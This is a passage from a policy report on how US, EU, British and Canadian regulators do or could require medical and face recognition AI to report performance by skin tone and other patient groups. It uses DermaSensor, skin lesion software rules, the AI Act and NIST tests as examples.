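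Few companies could afford that before they have any sales, but the number of cases grows quickly afterwards. DermaSensor said in 2025 that several hundred US doctors had already used its device on tens of thousands of lesions.

Missed cancers are hard to count in ordinary use. If doctors biopsy only the lesions that the device flags, its sensitivity appears to be 100% in every group. Someone therefore has to check the cleared lesions too, for example by following a random sample of them for a year.

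The FDA's main source of information after sale is adverse event reports. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries their products may have caused or contributed to, as well as some malfunctions. According to the FDA's decision summary in Innolitics' *DEN230008*, a cancer that DermaSensor misses in real use would count as an adverse event. But the doctor who finds a melanoma a year later may not know that another doctor scanned the spot and got "Monitor". Oximeter errors rarely led to reports for much the same reason.

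Even good reports can't show a gap between groups, because they count only failures, not how often the device was used. Suppose a manufacturer receives 20 reports of missed cancers, 18 in people with lighter skin and 2 in people with darker skin. If doctors had scanned 900 cancers in the first group and 100 in the second, the device would have missed 2% in both. If they had scanned 970 and 30, the same 20 reports would mean it missed 1.9% and 6.7%. Reports also often omit race and have no standard field for skin tone. A cluster of reports is a good reason to investigate, but a lack of them is not evidence that a product works equally well for everyone.

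### The surveillance clause for skin lesion software

The March 2026 regulation on skin lesion software, 21 CFR 878.1820, goes beyond adverse event reports. Besides testing and labeling, it requires the manufacturer to run a surveillance study after sale under a protocol the FDA considers appropriate. The study must show that the device performs as the regulation requires, and the protocol must set requirements for starting the study, enrolling patients and reporting to the FDA.

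The clause exists partly because some patient groups are small. The FDA's advisers had suggested that studies done after a device goes on sale could make up for limited earlier data on patients who seldom get skin cancer. The agency explained in the Federal Register that surveillance may provide more information about groups for which it had little data at the time of review.

The regulation sets no dates, but the explanation gives a timetable that the FDA "generally" expects. The last column of the table adds up the time for the steps if each takes as long as allowed.

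| Step | Expected by | Months after clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer submits the protocol | 30 days after clearance | 1 |
| FDA approves the protocol | 90 days after clearance | 3 |
| First patient enrols | 6 months after approval | 9 |
| 20% of patients have enrolled | 12 months after approval | 15 |
| 50% have enrolled | 24 months after approval | 27 |
| All have enrolled | 36 months after approval | 39 |
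| Final report | 3 months after the last follow-up visit | 42 or more |

The manufacturer should also send a progress report every year, and an enrolment report every six months if it misses a milestone.

In the three and a half years before the final report arrives, the company may replace the software version it studied. The milestones are also based on total enrolment, so a company could reach 50% without recruiting anyone with dark skin. The FDA could prevent this when it approves a protocol by setting separate targets for each skin type, covering the number of cancers as well as patients.

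The agency can also waive the study if it decides, on "the totality of the premarket data", that the evidence is already sufficient. The regulation doesn't say what would be sufficient for a small group, so a reviewer could waive the study because of an excellent overall result, even if the manufacturer had tested only two melanomas on dark skin. Anyone who copies the clause should allow a waiver only when the manufacturer has tested a stated minimum number of cases in each group named in the labeling.

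The timetable's only stated consequence for delay is extra enrolment reports. The legal consequences could be much heavier. A device must comply with its special controls to stay in class II, and one that doesn't could fall into class III and need premarket approval. But the FDA may hesitate to take a useful device off the market over slow recruitment, and manufacturers know this.

### DermaSensor's study after sale

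DermaSensor is subject to such a requirement, although under a separate regulation. When the FDA authorized the device in January 2024, it required the company to do further testing in groups representative of the US population. The Hospitalist reported that these were to include groups with few melanomas in the earlier studies.

The company's study compares the device's sensitivity with that of primary care doctors on lesions that may be melanoma. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *DermaSensor Postmarket Surveillance Study*, a copy of the public registry entry, lists three sites and 396 planned patients aged 40 and over. Patients of any ethnic group can take part, but the entry gives no target for skin type.

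That is probably too few patients to answer the question. If each patient has one lesion and melanoma is as common as among patients of this age in the main study, the new study will find about 21 melanomas, 5 of them in people with skin types IV to VI. Even if the company recruited only people with those skin types, it would probably find about 13. If the device caught 12 of those 13, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 67% to 99%. The study may find more melanomas than these estimates because it accepts only lesions that look suspicious for melanoma, but it would need about ten times the estimated 13 to reach the 139 in Walston and colleagues' calculation.

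The study also excludes the palms and soles, where a large share of melanomas in people with dark skin occur. This is consistent with the instruction in the device's labeling not to use it there, but it means that even a good result would cover only some of the melanomas these patients get.

The study seems to have started on time. Syfrah (2024), another copy of the registry entry, lists October 8, 2024 as the date the first patient enrolled and April 11, 2027 as the expected date of the last visit for the main result. If the FDA approved the protocol on April 11, 2024, 90 days after authorization, the first patient enrolled just within the six months allowed, and the last visit would fall exactly 36 months after approval. The company therefore appears to be following the same timetable that the FDA later published for other skin lesion software.

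On that timetable, half of the patients should have enrolled by April 2026. The registry entry gives only the planned total, so a doctor can't tell from it whether the company reached that milestone or how many of the patients have dark skin. A regulator could easily fix this by publishing enrolment by group every year.

### Study orders, recalls and misleading labels

Most AI-enabled devices have no surveillance clause in their special controls. For these, section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA order a manufacturer to study a class II or class III device already on sale. The device must meet one of several conditions, and the most relevant for AI is that its failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. A program that misses melanomas would probably qualify, but one that only reorders a radiologist's reading list might not. The manufacturer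 has 30 days to submit a plan and must begin the study within 15 months of the order. The FDA can normally require up to three years of surveillance.

Section 522 would work well for a suspected performance gap between patient groups, because it lets the FDA order a study of one specific question. But the FDA has to suspect a problem first, and adverse event reports are unlikely to give it reason to.

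For class III devices, the FDA can make a study a condition of approval. This gives the FDA more influence, because the company needs the approval to sell its product. But few AI-enabled devices are in class III, and the FDA moved skin lesion software out of it in 2026.

Studies ordered in either way are often slow. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that most of the studies the FDA had required as a condition of approval since 2007 were still under way, and that most of the section 522 studies ordered since 2008 were inactive. An inactive study doesn't always mean the manufacturer failed, because the FDA closes a study if the product leaves the market and sometimes merges several orders into one. Still, a regulator shouldn't assume that an ordered study will produce a result while the product is on sale.

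If evidence of a problem emerges, the manufacturer may recall the product, which can mean correcting it instead of removing it. Manufacturers start most recalls themselves, and the FDA can order one only when serious harm or death is reasonably likely. DermaSensor began a recall in October 2025 because some units might not meet specifications and could give incorrect results or delay a referral. According to RegDataLab's *Z-0583-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025), the recall covered 343 units, 9 of which were affected, and the notice doesn't mention skin tone.

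Recalls work well for this kind of fault, where a unit differs from its specification. But a device can perform worse for one patient group even when every unit works as designed. If the company never promised a minimum level of performance on dark skin, a sensitivity of 80% in that group does not breach the specification.

Misbranding law may be more useful here. A device is misbranded if its labeling is false or misleading, including by omitting important facts. Suppose a label says a program performs comparably across skin tones, and a later study finds sensitivities of 95% and 80% for two skin tone groups. The company would have to correct the label or risk enforcement. The case is stronger for skin lesion software, because its labeling must identify groups for whom the device may not perform as expected. A claim or required statement about each group before sale therefore gives the FDA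 a basis for enforcement after sale.

### Testing by group at every update

A company can also create a gap itself by updating its software. Under 510(k) rules, it needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA thinks most changes to the algorithm in skin lesion software would qualify, including new training data and a different cut-off for a positive result. But the company is the first to judge whether a change is significant, and smaller changes need no new submission.

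In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), in which the manufacturer describes its planned changes and how it will test them. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without a new submission. The Congressional Research Service notes that such a plan includes performance requirements for the changes, and labeling or notification requirements. The FDA finalized nonbinding guidance on the plans for AI-enabled devices in August 2025.

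The Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026) already sets binding rules, called special controls, for software that makes measurements from medical images and has a change plan. The first product of this type, from Caption Health, estimates how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. The manufacturer must document the planned changes, the methods for validating them and the risks. The labeling must give the software's current performance and version history, and explain how users will learn about changes.

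These rules come close to requiring a new subgroup report with every update. But their examples of subsets to test, like those in the special controls for other radiology software, don't include demographic groups. The rules also leave each plan to specify the performance requirements for updates, so a company could propose a plan that checks only the overall result.

An overall result can improve while a small group loses out. Suppose a program is tested on 900 cancers on lighter skin and 100 on darker skin:

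| Version | Found on lighter skin | Found on darker skin | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 810 of 900 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 90% |
| Updated | 837 of 900 (93%) | 83 of 100 (83%) | 92% |

A plan that requires only an overall sensitivity of 90% would allow this update. Yet even 100 cancers on darker skin can be enough to detect the loss of sensitivity in that group, because both versions are tested on the same images. If the update misses 8 of these cancers that the current version found, and finds 1 that the current version missed, sensitivity drops by 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 13 points.

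To prevent such losses, a change plan could include these terms:

- The company tests the old and new versions on the same cases, with a stated minimum number of cancers in each group.
- The new version meets the original minimum and non-disparity margin in every group that has a pass mark.
- No group loses more than a set amount compared with the version that the FDA first cleared. If the comparison were only with the previous version, five updates that each cost a group 2 points could add up to 10.
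- If an update fails, the company withholds it or applies for a new clearance.
- The labeling shows the results by group for the current version and earlier ones.

The FDA could ask for these terms in guidance now, or make them binding by adding them to special controls. The extra work would be modest for a company that already has a suitable test set, and in return the company could release updates without waiting for the FDA.

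### Duties on hospitals and software suppliers

Even a program that never changes can perform differently in a new hospital, so its users have to take some of the responsibility. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In May 2024 the US health department issued a rule, 45 CFR 92.210, that applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers AI and simpler tools such as paper flowcharts, whether or not the FDA regulates them.

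The rule requires hospitals and other covered organizations to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use any of those characteristics as an input. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools. These duties took effect in May 2025.

The focus on inputs suits a kidney function formula that adjusts for race, but it largely misses the problem with oximeters, which don't use the patient's race as an input. Neither does a program that examines a photograph of a mole. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such tools, but the duty to search for risky ones may not cover them. The rule also doesn't require hospitals to measure accuracy by group. A small clinic could hardly do so alone, because it might see no melanomas on dark skin in a decade.

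Hospitals therefore depend on information from suppliers. A January 2024 rule from the federal office for health information technology applies to companies that want federal certification for their patient record systems. These companies must let users see 31 details about any predictive tool they supply as part of the system, including whether it uses race as an input, how valid and fair its predictions were in testing, and how the company monitors it over time. The rule covers software that the FDA doesn't review, including some of the deterioration scores built into record systems.

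The disclosure rule took effect in January 2025, but in December 2025 the same office proposed removing the requirement as part of a wider effort to reduce regulation. Court challenges to the Section 1557 rule have mostly concerned its provisions on gender identity. A hospital or supplier should check the current text of both rules, at 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11) for disclosure and 45 CFR 92.210 for Section 1557, before relying on them.

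In the meantime, a hospital can protect itself through its contracts. As a condition of purchase, it could require results by patient group for the current version, notice of any update that changes those results, and a right to cancel if the supplier stops providing them.

### Lawsuits over oximeters

Patients and clinics can also sue. In November 2023 Roots Community Health Center, a clinic in Oakland, California, sued several companies that make or sell oximeters. It wanted to stop them from selling the devices in the state without clear warnings about errors on dark skin. Plaintiffs in a separate class action in New York claimed that the Apple Watch's blood oxygen feature worked less well on dark skin, but a federal court dismissed the case in 2023.

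By the end of 2025, neither case had produced a ruling that a company must test its products by skin tone. Lawsuits are a slow and unreliable way to create such a duty because a court usually decides whether a company misled or harmed particular people, not how it should design a study. They can still help because a court can order a company to hand over internal test results that the public would otherwise never see.

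The route to market affects whether such cases can go ahead. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that premarket approval blocks many claims under state law, but in an earlier case it allowed more of them for devices cleared through 510(k). Oximeters and most AI-enabled devices are cleared this way. Detailed special controls might give manufacturers the new defence that a specific federal requirement overrides state law. A regulator that adds such controls should therefore be ready to enforce them itself.

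### Proposals for monitoring after sale

Several official bodies have asked whether the FDA needs new powers over AI products already in use. In 2024 the GAO recommended that the FDA identify the legal changes that would best allow it to oversee AI-enabled devices and report them to Congress. The Congressional Research Service reports that others consider the FDA's existing powers sufficient.

In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in practice, with comments due by December 1. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*, the questions covered performance measures, evaluation methods, data sources, the events that should trigger a closer look, and how people use the devices. The agency was particularly interested in drift, a change in performance as patients, equipment or medical practice change.

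Drift is another reason to monitor groups separately. Suppose a program has a sensitivity of 92% on lighter skin and 80% on darker skin, and the share of cancers on darker skin at a clinic rises from 10% to 30%. Overall sensitivity falls from 90.8% to 88.4%, although the program works as well as before in each group. Someone who saw only the overall figure might retrain the program or look for a technical fault, without realizing that the program had been less sensitive on darker skin from the start.

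The FDA's earlier draft guidance contains most of what is needed to monitor performance by patient group after sale. According to Yoo and Bailey's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, the draft recommends subgroup analysis before sale and a plan to detect and correct changes in performance afterwards. The FDA could easily combine the two in the final version by asking for results by group in the monitoring plan.

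Congress has also ordered the FDA to assess its powers to monitor AI-enabled devices after sale and to report any legal changes it needs. The report was due within 90 days of the agency's 2026 funding becoming law in November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's June 2026 account mentions the order but no completed report.

The most useful new power for subgroup reporting would let the FDA require regular results by group for any AI-enabled device that went on sale with little evidence for some patients. Under section 522, the FDA first has to show that a device's failure would be likely to cause serious harm. The new power could instead apply whenever a group in the labeling had fewer than a set number of cases, and end once the manufacturer had collected enough.

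## European and British rules on performance by group

Unlike the United States, the European Union has a general law on AI that mentions performance for particular groups of people. But the law's main duties will not apply to medical devices until August 2028, and a pending reform could exempt devices from most of it. For now, makers of medical AI have to comply with the EU's device law, which does not require results by group. Britain and Canada rely mainly on guidance.

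### What EU device law requires now

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), officially *Regulation (EU) 2017/745*, requires a device to be safe and effective and to perform as its manufacturer intended. Manufacturers generally hire a notified body to review a device before sale, rather than submitting it to a government agency. A notified body is a testing organization that a national government has authorized to check the evidence and issue a certificate. Most devices in the lowest risk class do not need this review.

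Annex XIV, *Clinical evaluation and post-market clinical follow-up* (2017), requires the manufacturer's evaluation plan to include "a clear specification of intended target groups". Article 61, reproduced in MedDeviceGuide's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745*, requires the manufacturer to specify and justify the level of clinical evidence it considers sufficient, and the notified body can reject the justification.

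Chapter VI of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* lets a manufacturer use published literature about another device as evidence, instead of running a new study, if it can show that the two devices are equivalent. If the older device has no results by skin tone, the new one can end up without them too, as can happen with the 510(k) comparison in the United States.

The MDR does not require separate results by sex, age, ethnicity or skin tone. Its annex on clinical investigations comes closest. The investigation plan must explain how well the participants represent the target population, and give information on any vulnerable participants, such as children, pregnant women or older people. These rules concern who takes part, not how results are reported. A notified body could still require results by group, on the grounds that a manufacturer needs evidence for every group it claims to serve. But each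 notified body would decide this for itself, and manufacturers can choose which one to hire.

The rules on follow-up after sale are more useful. Every manufacturer must collect data on its device's performance instead of waiting for complaints. For devices above the lowest class, it must also write a safety report, once a year for the riskier classes and at least every two years for class IIa. The report gives sales figures and estimates the size and other characteristics of the population using the device. These reports could supply some of the information on use whose absence makes US adverse event reports hard to interpret, although the MDR does not say which characteristics to include.

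The MDR also requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in certain incidents. If a program has missed more cancers on dark skin than on light skin since it first went on sale, that gap would not trigger this duty, because it is not an increase.

### The AI Act's duties on data

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places most of its duties on the provider, the company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name. A hospital or doctor that uses the system is a deployer. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need a notified body's assessment.

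Article 10 applies first, while a provider is still assembling its data. It introduced a new duty to check datasets against quality criteria, as van Bekkum explained in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (2024). The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. (Bias here means a harmful skew, not the average error of a measurement.) Providers must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. They must also identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance.

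The datasets must also be "sufficiently representative", a term the Act does not define. A test set could mirror the patient population and still include only a few cancers on dark skin, as it could under the US regulation on skin lesion software.

A notified body could object on a different ground, because Article 10 also requires data sets to have "appropriate statistical properties", where applicable for the groups the system is intended for. A data set with only a handful of cancers from a group is hard to describe as appropriate for measuring sensitivity in that group. However, the Act gives no minimum number, so the provider and the notified body have to settle between them how many are enough.

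### Permission to use sensitive data

To look for a performance gap between groups, a provider needs to know who belongs to which group. EU data protection law restricts the use of special categories of personal data, which include health and racial or ethnic origin but not sex or age. The AI Act therefore gives limited permission to use these data to detect and correct bias. A July 2026 law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved this permission from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to AI systems that are not high-risk.

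The provider must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorized people have access, and the provider documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
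- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The ban on access by other parties makes it harder to pool cases from several hospitals. Each hospital could instead run the program on its own patients and send the provider only totals, such as "19 of 22 cancers found in people with dark skin". Very small totals could still identify someone, so hospitals may need to merge some groups.

The deletion rule is a bigger problem for software that is updated, because a provider that has deleted its skin tone records can't compare how the old and new versions perform by group. The provider could argue that it has not finished correcting bias while it is still releasing updates, but it is unclear from the text whether that argument works.

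Providers can avoid some of this by asking patients for explicit consent, which is a separate legal basis under data protection law. Consent is practical in a new study where a trained rater assesses each participant's skin. Article 4a matters more for old records, because the patients may be impossible to contact.

The permission already applies, two years before the duty to check medical devices for bias takes effect. According to the Omnibus, this lets providers prepare. The AI Act therefore doesn't prevent companies from starting the work before 2028.

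### What "when appropriate" leaves open

The provider has to write instructions for deployers of the system. The European Commission's *Article 13* lists what the instructions contain, including "when appropriate, its performance regarding specific persons or groups of persons" on whom the provider intends the system to be used.

The provider therefore makes the initial decision about whether doctors see any results by group. The Act also doesn't specify which groups count, which measure to use, how many cases are enough or whether a result needs a confidence interval.

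The developer of the invented skin cancer program in the specimen report could argue that the program's 4-point gap between the lightest and darkest skin is not statistically significant, and that a separate figure would only confuse doctors. A notified body could reply that the study does not rule out a gap of almost 10 points, and that doctors ought to know this. The notified body's argument seems stronger, but the words "when appropriate" allow either position.

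Other parts of Article 13 are firmer. The instructions must always state the system's accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy or put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. A provider that knows its program misses more cancers on dark skin would find it hard to justify leaving that out. The vague clause mostly helps a provider that never measured the gap, but Article 10 requires providers to look for bias, which should make the failure to measure harder to excuse.

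The rule for technical documentation, which the notified body and the authorities can inspect, is stricter. Annex IV requires the documentation to cover "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons" on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and it omits the qualifier "when appropriate". A notified body may therefore see results that hospitals never receive, much as the FDA's files on oximeters contained more about skin colour than the public summaries did.

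The Commission has to write a simplified form for this documentation, which small companies and small mid-caps (firms somewhat too large to meet the small-company definition) may use. Many developers of medical AI are small, so it matters whether the form keeps a space for results by group.

None of these provisions sets a minimum performance for each group or a maximum difference in performance between groups. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and testing against thresholds fixed in advance, but the provider proposes the thresholds. To tighten Article 13, a drafter could replace "when appropriate" with a duty to report the number of cases, the result and the confidence interval for each listed group, or to explain why a result is missing.

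### Monitoring and fines

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and to check that it still complies with the Act. For a medical device, the provider can build this into the follow-up that the MDR already requires. The Commission was going to issue a binding template for the monitoring plan, but the Omnibus replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2, 2027. If the template includes a table of results by group, many companies will probably fill it in.

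Two sets of rules govern incident reports. The device rules cover a missed cancer, while the AI Act's own reporting duty for medical devices covers only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as discrimination law. Each missed cancer on dark skin can look like an ordinary device incident, so a possible breach of discrimination law becomes visible only after someone sorts the cases by group.

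The maximum fine for breaching a provider's main duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, and the Omnibus extended this concession to small mid-caps. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million now faces a maximum fine of €3 million instead of €15 million.

National authorities, usually the ones that already supervise medical devices, would impose these fines. The Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office sole authority over some AI systems, but not those related to medical devices. It also lets national equality bodies obtain documentation from the authorities if the bodies need it for their work. An equality body that suspected that a skin cancer program was discriminatory could therefore ask for the accuracy figures in the technical documentation, even if the instructions omitted them.

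### Dates, standards and a possible exit for devices

The Omnibus postponed the start of the duties on high-risk medical devices from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. One reason was to have technical standards ready first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The duties start earlier for high-risk uses outside product law, such as hiring.

The Act does not specify sample sizes or statistical methods, but a standard could supply them. A provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. In July 2026 the Omnibus still described the standards as delayed. The conditions for using sensitive data may get no standard at all. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, a presentation by Davenport, a member of the committee responsible, marked the original Article 10(5), which set those conditions, as "not being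 standardised currently".

A company that sells the first unit of a model before August 2, 2028 can also keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for use by public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design has not changed.

A company that finds in 2029 that its program performs worse on dark skin might want to retrain it on more suitable images, but a significant change would subject the program to the full set of duties, so leaving it alone would be cheaper. The Commission could reduce this incentive by giving companies extra time to comply when an update corrects a gap between groups.

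The Commission could also narrow these duties before they take effect. The Omnibus requires it to specify, by August 2, 2027, where it can limit the Act's requirements because a product law already gives equal or better protection. The duty to report performance for specific groups should remain, since the MDR has no equivalent.

The larger threat to these duties is a separate reform of the MDR that the European Commission (2025) proposed in December 2025. It would move medical devices to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to products listed there, and they do not include Articles 10, 13, 72 or 99 (on penalties). On a literal reading, the permission to use sensitive data in Article 4a would also stop applying to medical devices.

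The German testing association TÜV-Verband warned against such an exit in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026). Its members earn money from testing products and so have an interest in keeping the requirements, but the concern is reasonable. The Omnibus made the same change for machinery and, in exchange, ordered the Commission to write matching AI requirements into machinery law by August 2028. If the device reform contains a similar order, reporting of results by group could continue in a new form. Otherwise, it would again depend on what each notified body asks for.

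Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on November 25 that the European Parliament would vote on the reform in December. Until a change becomes law, developers should plan for August 2028.

### The British equity review

The Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU law, govern devices in Great Britain, while Northern Ireland follows the MDR. In March 2024 the government published *Equity in Medical Devices*, an independent review led by Margaret Whitehead, a professor of public health. It covered AI-assisted devices, genetic risk scores and optical devices such as oximeters, and made 18 recommendations.

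The panel accepted that oximeters can overestimate oxygen in people with darker skin. It found no studies showing that this had affected care in the National Health Service (NHS), but thought the potential for harm was clear. It wanted better advice for people using existing oximeters, and approval standards that require enough clinical data to show accuracy on darker skin as well as overall. Martin and colleagues' study in English intensive care units has since provided strong British evidence on accuracy, but not on patients' outcomes.

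The panel warned that AI programs trained mostly on images of lighter skin could miss skin cancer in people with darker skin. It called for openness about how diverse a product's data are and for more resources for regulators. It also wanted all but the simplest AI devices to be in class IIa or higher. Many medical software products in Great Britain are in class I, which lets manufacturers certify them without an outside check. Requiring manufacturers to report performance by group would achieve little for these products if nobody outside the company read the evidence before sale.

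The government accepted the review's conclusions. It said that the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices, was now asking applicants to describe how they would address bias. A manufacturer could do this without publishing any results for darker skin.

Since June 2025, the MHRA has required manufacturers to monitor their devices actively and report on safety and performance in more detail. The rules do not include a skin tone test. The agency has also proposed putting more software in higher risk classes, and in September 2025 it announced a national commission to advise on regulating AI in healthcare.

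Discrimination law applies separately. *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, notes that the Equality Act 2010 protects people from discrimination by automated systems as well as by humans. A patient could in principle bring a claim over a program that works poorly on dark skin, but would need results by group to prove the discrimination.

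### Health Canada's guidance

Health Canada's *Pre-market Guidance for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) is more specific than the British request. Health Canada asks manufacturers to consider characteristics such as sex, gender, age and ethnicity throughout a product's life, and to use data that reflect the patients who will use the device in Canada, including their skin pigmentation. The guidance doesn't bind manufacturers the way a regulation does. But Health Canada itself licenses devices above the lowest risk class, so a reviewer who finds the evidence for one group insufficient can ask for more before the product goes on sale.

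The FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA also published joint principles for machine learning devices in 2021. Under these principles, users should have access to information on "performance of the model for appropriate subgroups". The word "appropriate" leaves room for judgement about which groups to report, much as "when appropriate" does in the AI Act.

### One skin lesion classifier under each regime

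The program in the specimen report analyses phone photographs for general practitioners. In the EU it would be at least class IIa, and probably higher, because a missed melanoma can be fatal. The table assumes that the AI Act still applies to devices in August 2028 and that the program is not exempt as an older product.

| | EU device law | EU AI Act, from August 2028 | Great Britain | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
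| Measure | Performance for the stated target groups | Possible bias in the data, and accuracy for specific groups | Performance for the intended use, with a plan to address bias on request | Performance for the intended use, with differences between groups considered under guidance |
| Publish | Performance and limits in the instructions | Results by group in the instructions "when appropriate" | Performance and limits in the instructions | Performance and limits in the labeling |
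| Update | Clinical evaluation and regular safety reports | Monitoring plan and technical documentation | Monitoring data and safety reports | Evidence for significant changes to the licensed device |
| Who can act on an omission | Notified body and national authority | The same bodies, with fines under the Act | MHRA, and an approved body if the class requires one | Health Canada |

No regime in the table would automatically keep the program off the market for missing the specimen test's margin. From 2028, the developer would have to include the program's 87% sensitivity on the darkest skin in its EU technical documentation, but might be able to leave it out of the instructions. The US regulation on skin lesion software, 21 CFR 878.1820, is clearer on this point because it requires the labeling of the devices it covers to give performance for all clinically relevant subgroups.

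Publication is also limited under EU device law, which requires manufacturers to write a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices. If the program were in class IIb, a patient might find no official document with its results, even if the notified body had read all the results.

A company that omits results by group is most likely to face consequences before sale, when a notified body can withhold the certificate or Health Canada can refuse a licence. After sale, an EU authority could order the company to correct the instructions or take the program off the market, and the MHRA has similar powers in Great Britain. But an authority would first have to notice that a result was missing. A hospital can help by asking for the results by group before it buys, and by telling the authority if the company has none.

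## Requiring subgroup reports from AI that is not a medical device

The FDA, Health Canada and Europe's notified bodies can keep a medical device off the market until its maker supplies evidence. In the United States, nobody has that power over most software that recognizes faces, ranks job applicants or answers questions on any subject. Researchers and governments have instead tried public tests, required audits and penalties after harm occurs.

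### Public tests of face recognition

The best-known public test by skin tone, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), examined programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. This is a simpler task than recognizing faces. In two existing test collections, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin, so the researchers built a more balanced one from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Africa and Europe. The highest error rate of any program was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

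All three companies soon released new versions. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini tested these on the same photographs and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. They also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had left out, and found error rates of 31% and 23% for darker-skinned women. The comparison suggests that publicity prompted the improvements, but it wasn't a controlled experiment, and some of the gain could have come from tuning the programs to the test.

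The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, runs a much larger programme. Developers send NIST their face recognition software, and the agency tests it on photographs they haven't seen. In 2019 NIST reported that most of the algorithms it tested performed differently across demographic groups. False matches, in which a program mistakes one person for another, were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

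NIST's *FRTE Demographics* now gives each algorithm's best and worst false match rates among groups defined by region of birth, age and sex. The page also explains why false matches need a different remedy from failures to match two photographs of the same person. Those failures often occur because one photograph is poor, for example when a camera underexposes dark skin, so better cameras would prevent many of them. Better cameras would do little to reduce false matches, which occur even with excellent photographs, possibly because the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from a group.

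A search through a large collection of faces is harder than a comparison of two photographs. NIST currently tests such searches by comparing 858,098 photographs against a collection of other border photographs of about 350,000 people. NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. A false alarm occurs when the program matches someone who isn't in the collection to someone who is.

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (last updated December 2025) describes one result in which the false alarm rate for East Asian women is about 200 times the rate for East European women. In another, the rate for West African women is about 19 times as high. In a third, the rate is no more than 3 times as high, so large gaps are not inevitable.

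NIST warns that those multiples partly reflect who is in the collection. It holds 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women, and a larger group offers more chances for a mistake. If programs confuse people only with others of the same group, then for each pair of faces compared, the multiple for East Asian women falls from 200 to about 60 and the multiple for West African women rises from 19 to about 50. A public table by group can therefore mislead readers if it leaves out group sizes.

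The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* objects that a large ratio between groups can describe a tiny error. It cites a false match rate of 0.1% for Black women, ten times the rate for white men. That is a fair point about unlocking a phone, but errors accumulate when a search compares one face with many. Suppose a shop compares every customer with a watch list of 1,000 people who resemble the customer in age, sex and race. If each comparison is independent, a false match rate of 0.01% gives about 10% of customers a false alarm, and a rate of 0.1% gives 63% a false alarm. The shop would choose a stricter threshold to avoid this, but it would normally use the same threshold for everyone, so one group could still get far more false alarms than another.

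### What public testing changed

NIST can't block a product from sale, but its rankings give developers a reason to compete. In 2022 the French company Idemia advertised that its algorithm was the fairest of the 100 most accurate in NIST's test, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*. NIST also tests programs that estimate a person's age. In May 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that differences between groups were shrinking in the newest of these programs.

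This pressure works only on developers who take part. In 2020 the developer Rank One complained that several prominent competitors had not submitted an algorithm for at least three years, according to Biometric Update's *Rank One says latest NIST test results show its consistent face biometrics*. Rank One had an interest in saying so, but developers can indeed avoid the pressure by not submitting. Customers can also keep using old software long after better versions exist, a risk that NIST's Grother lists in slides from 2026.

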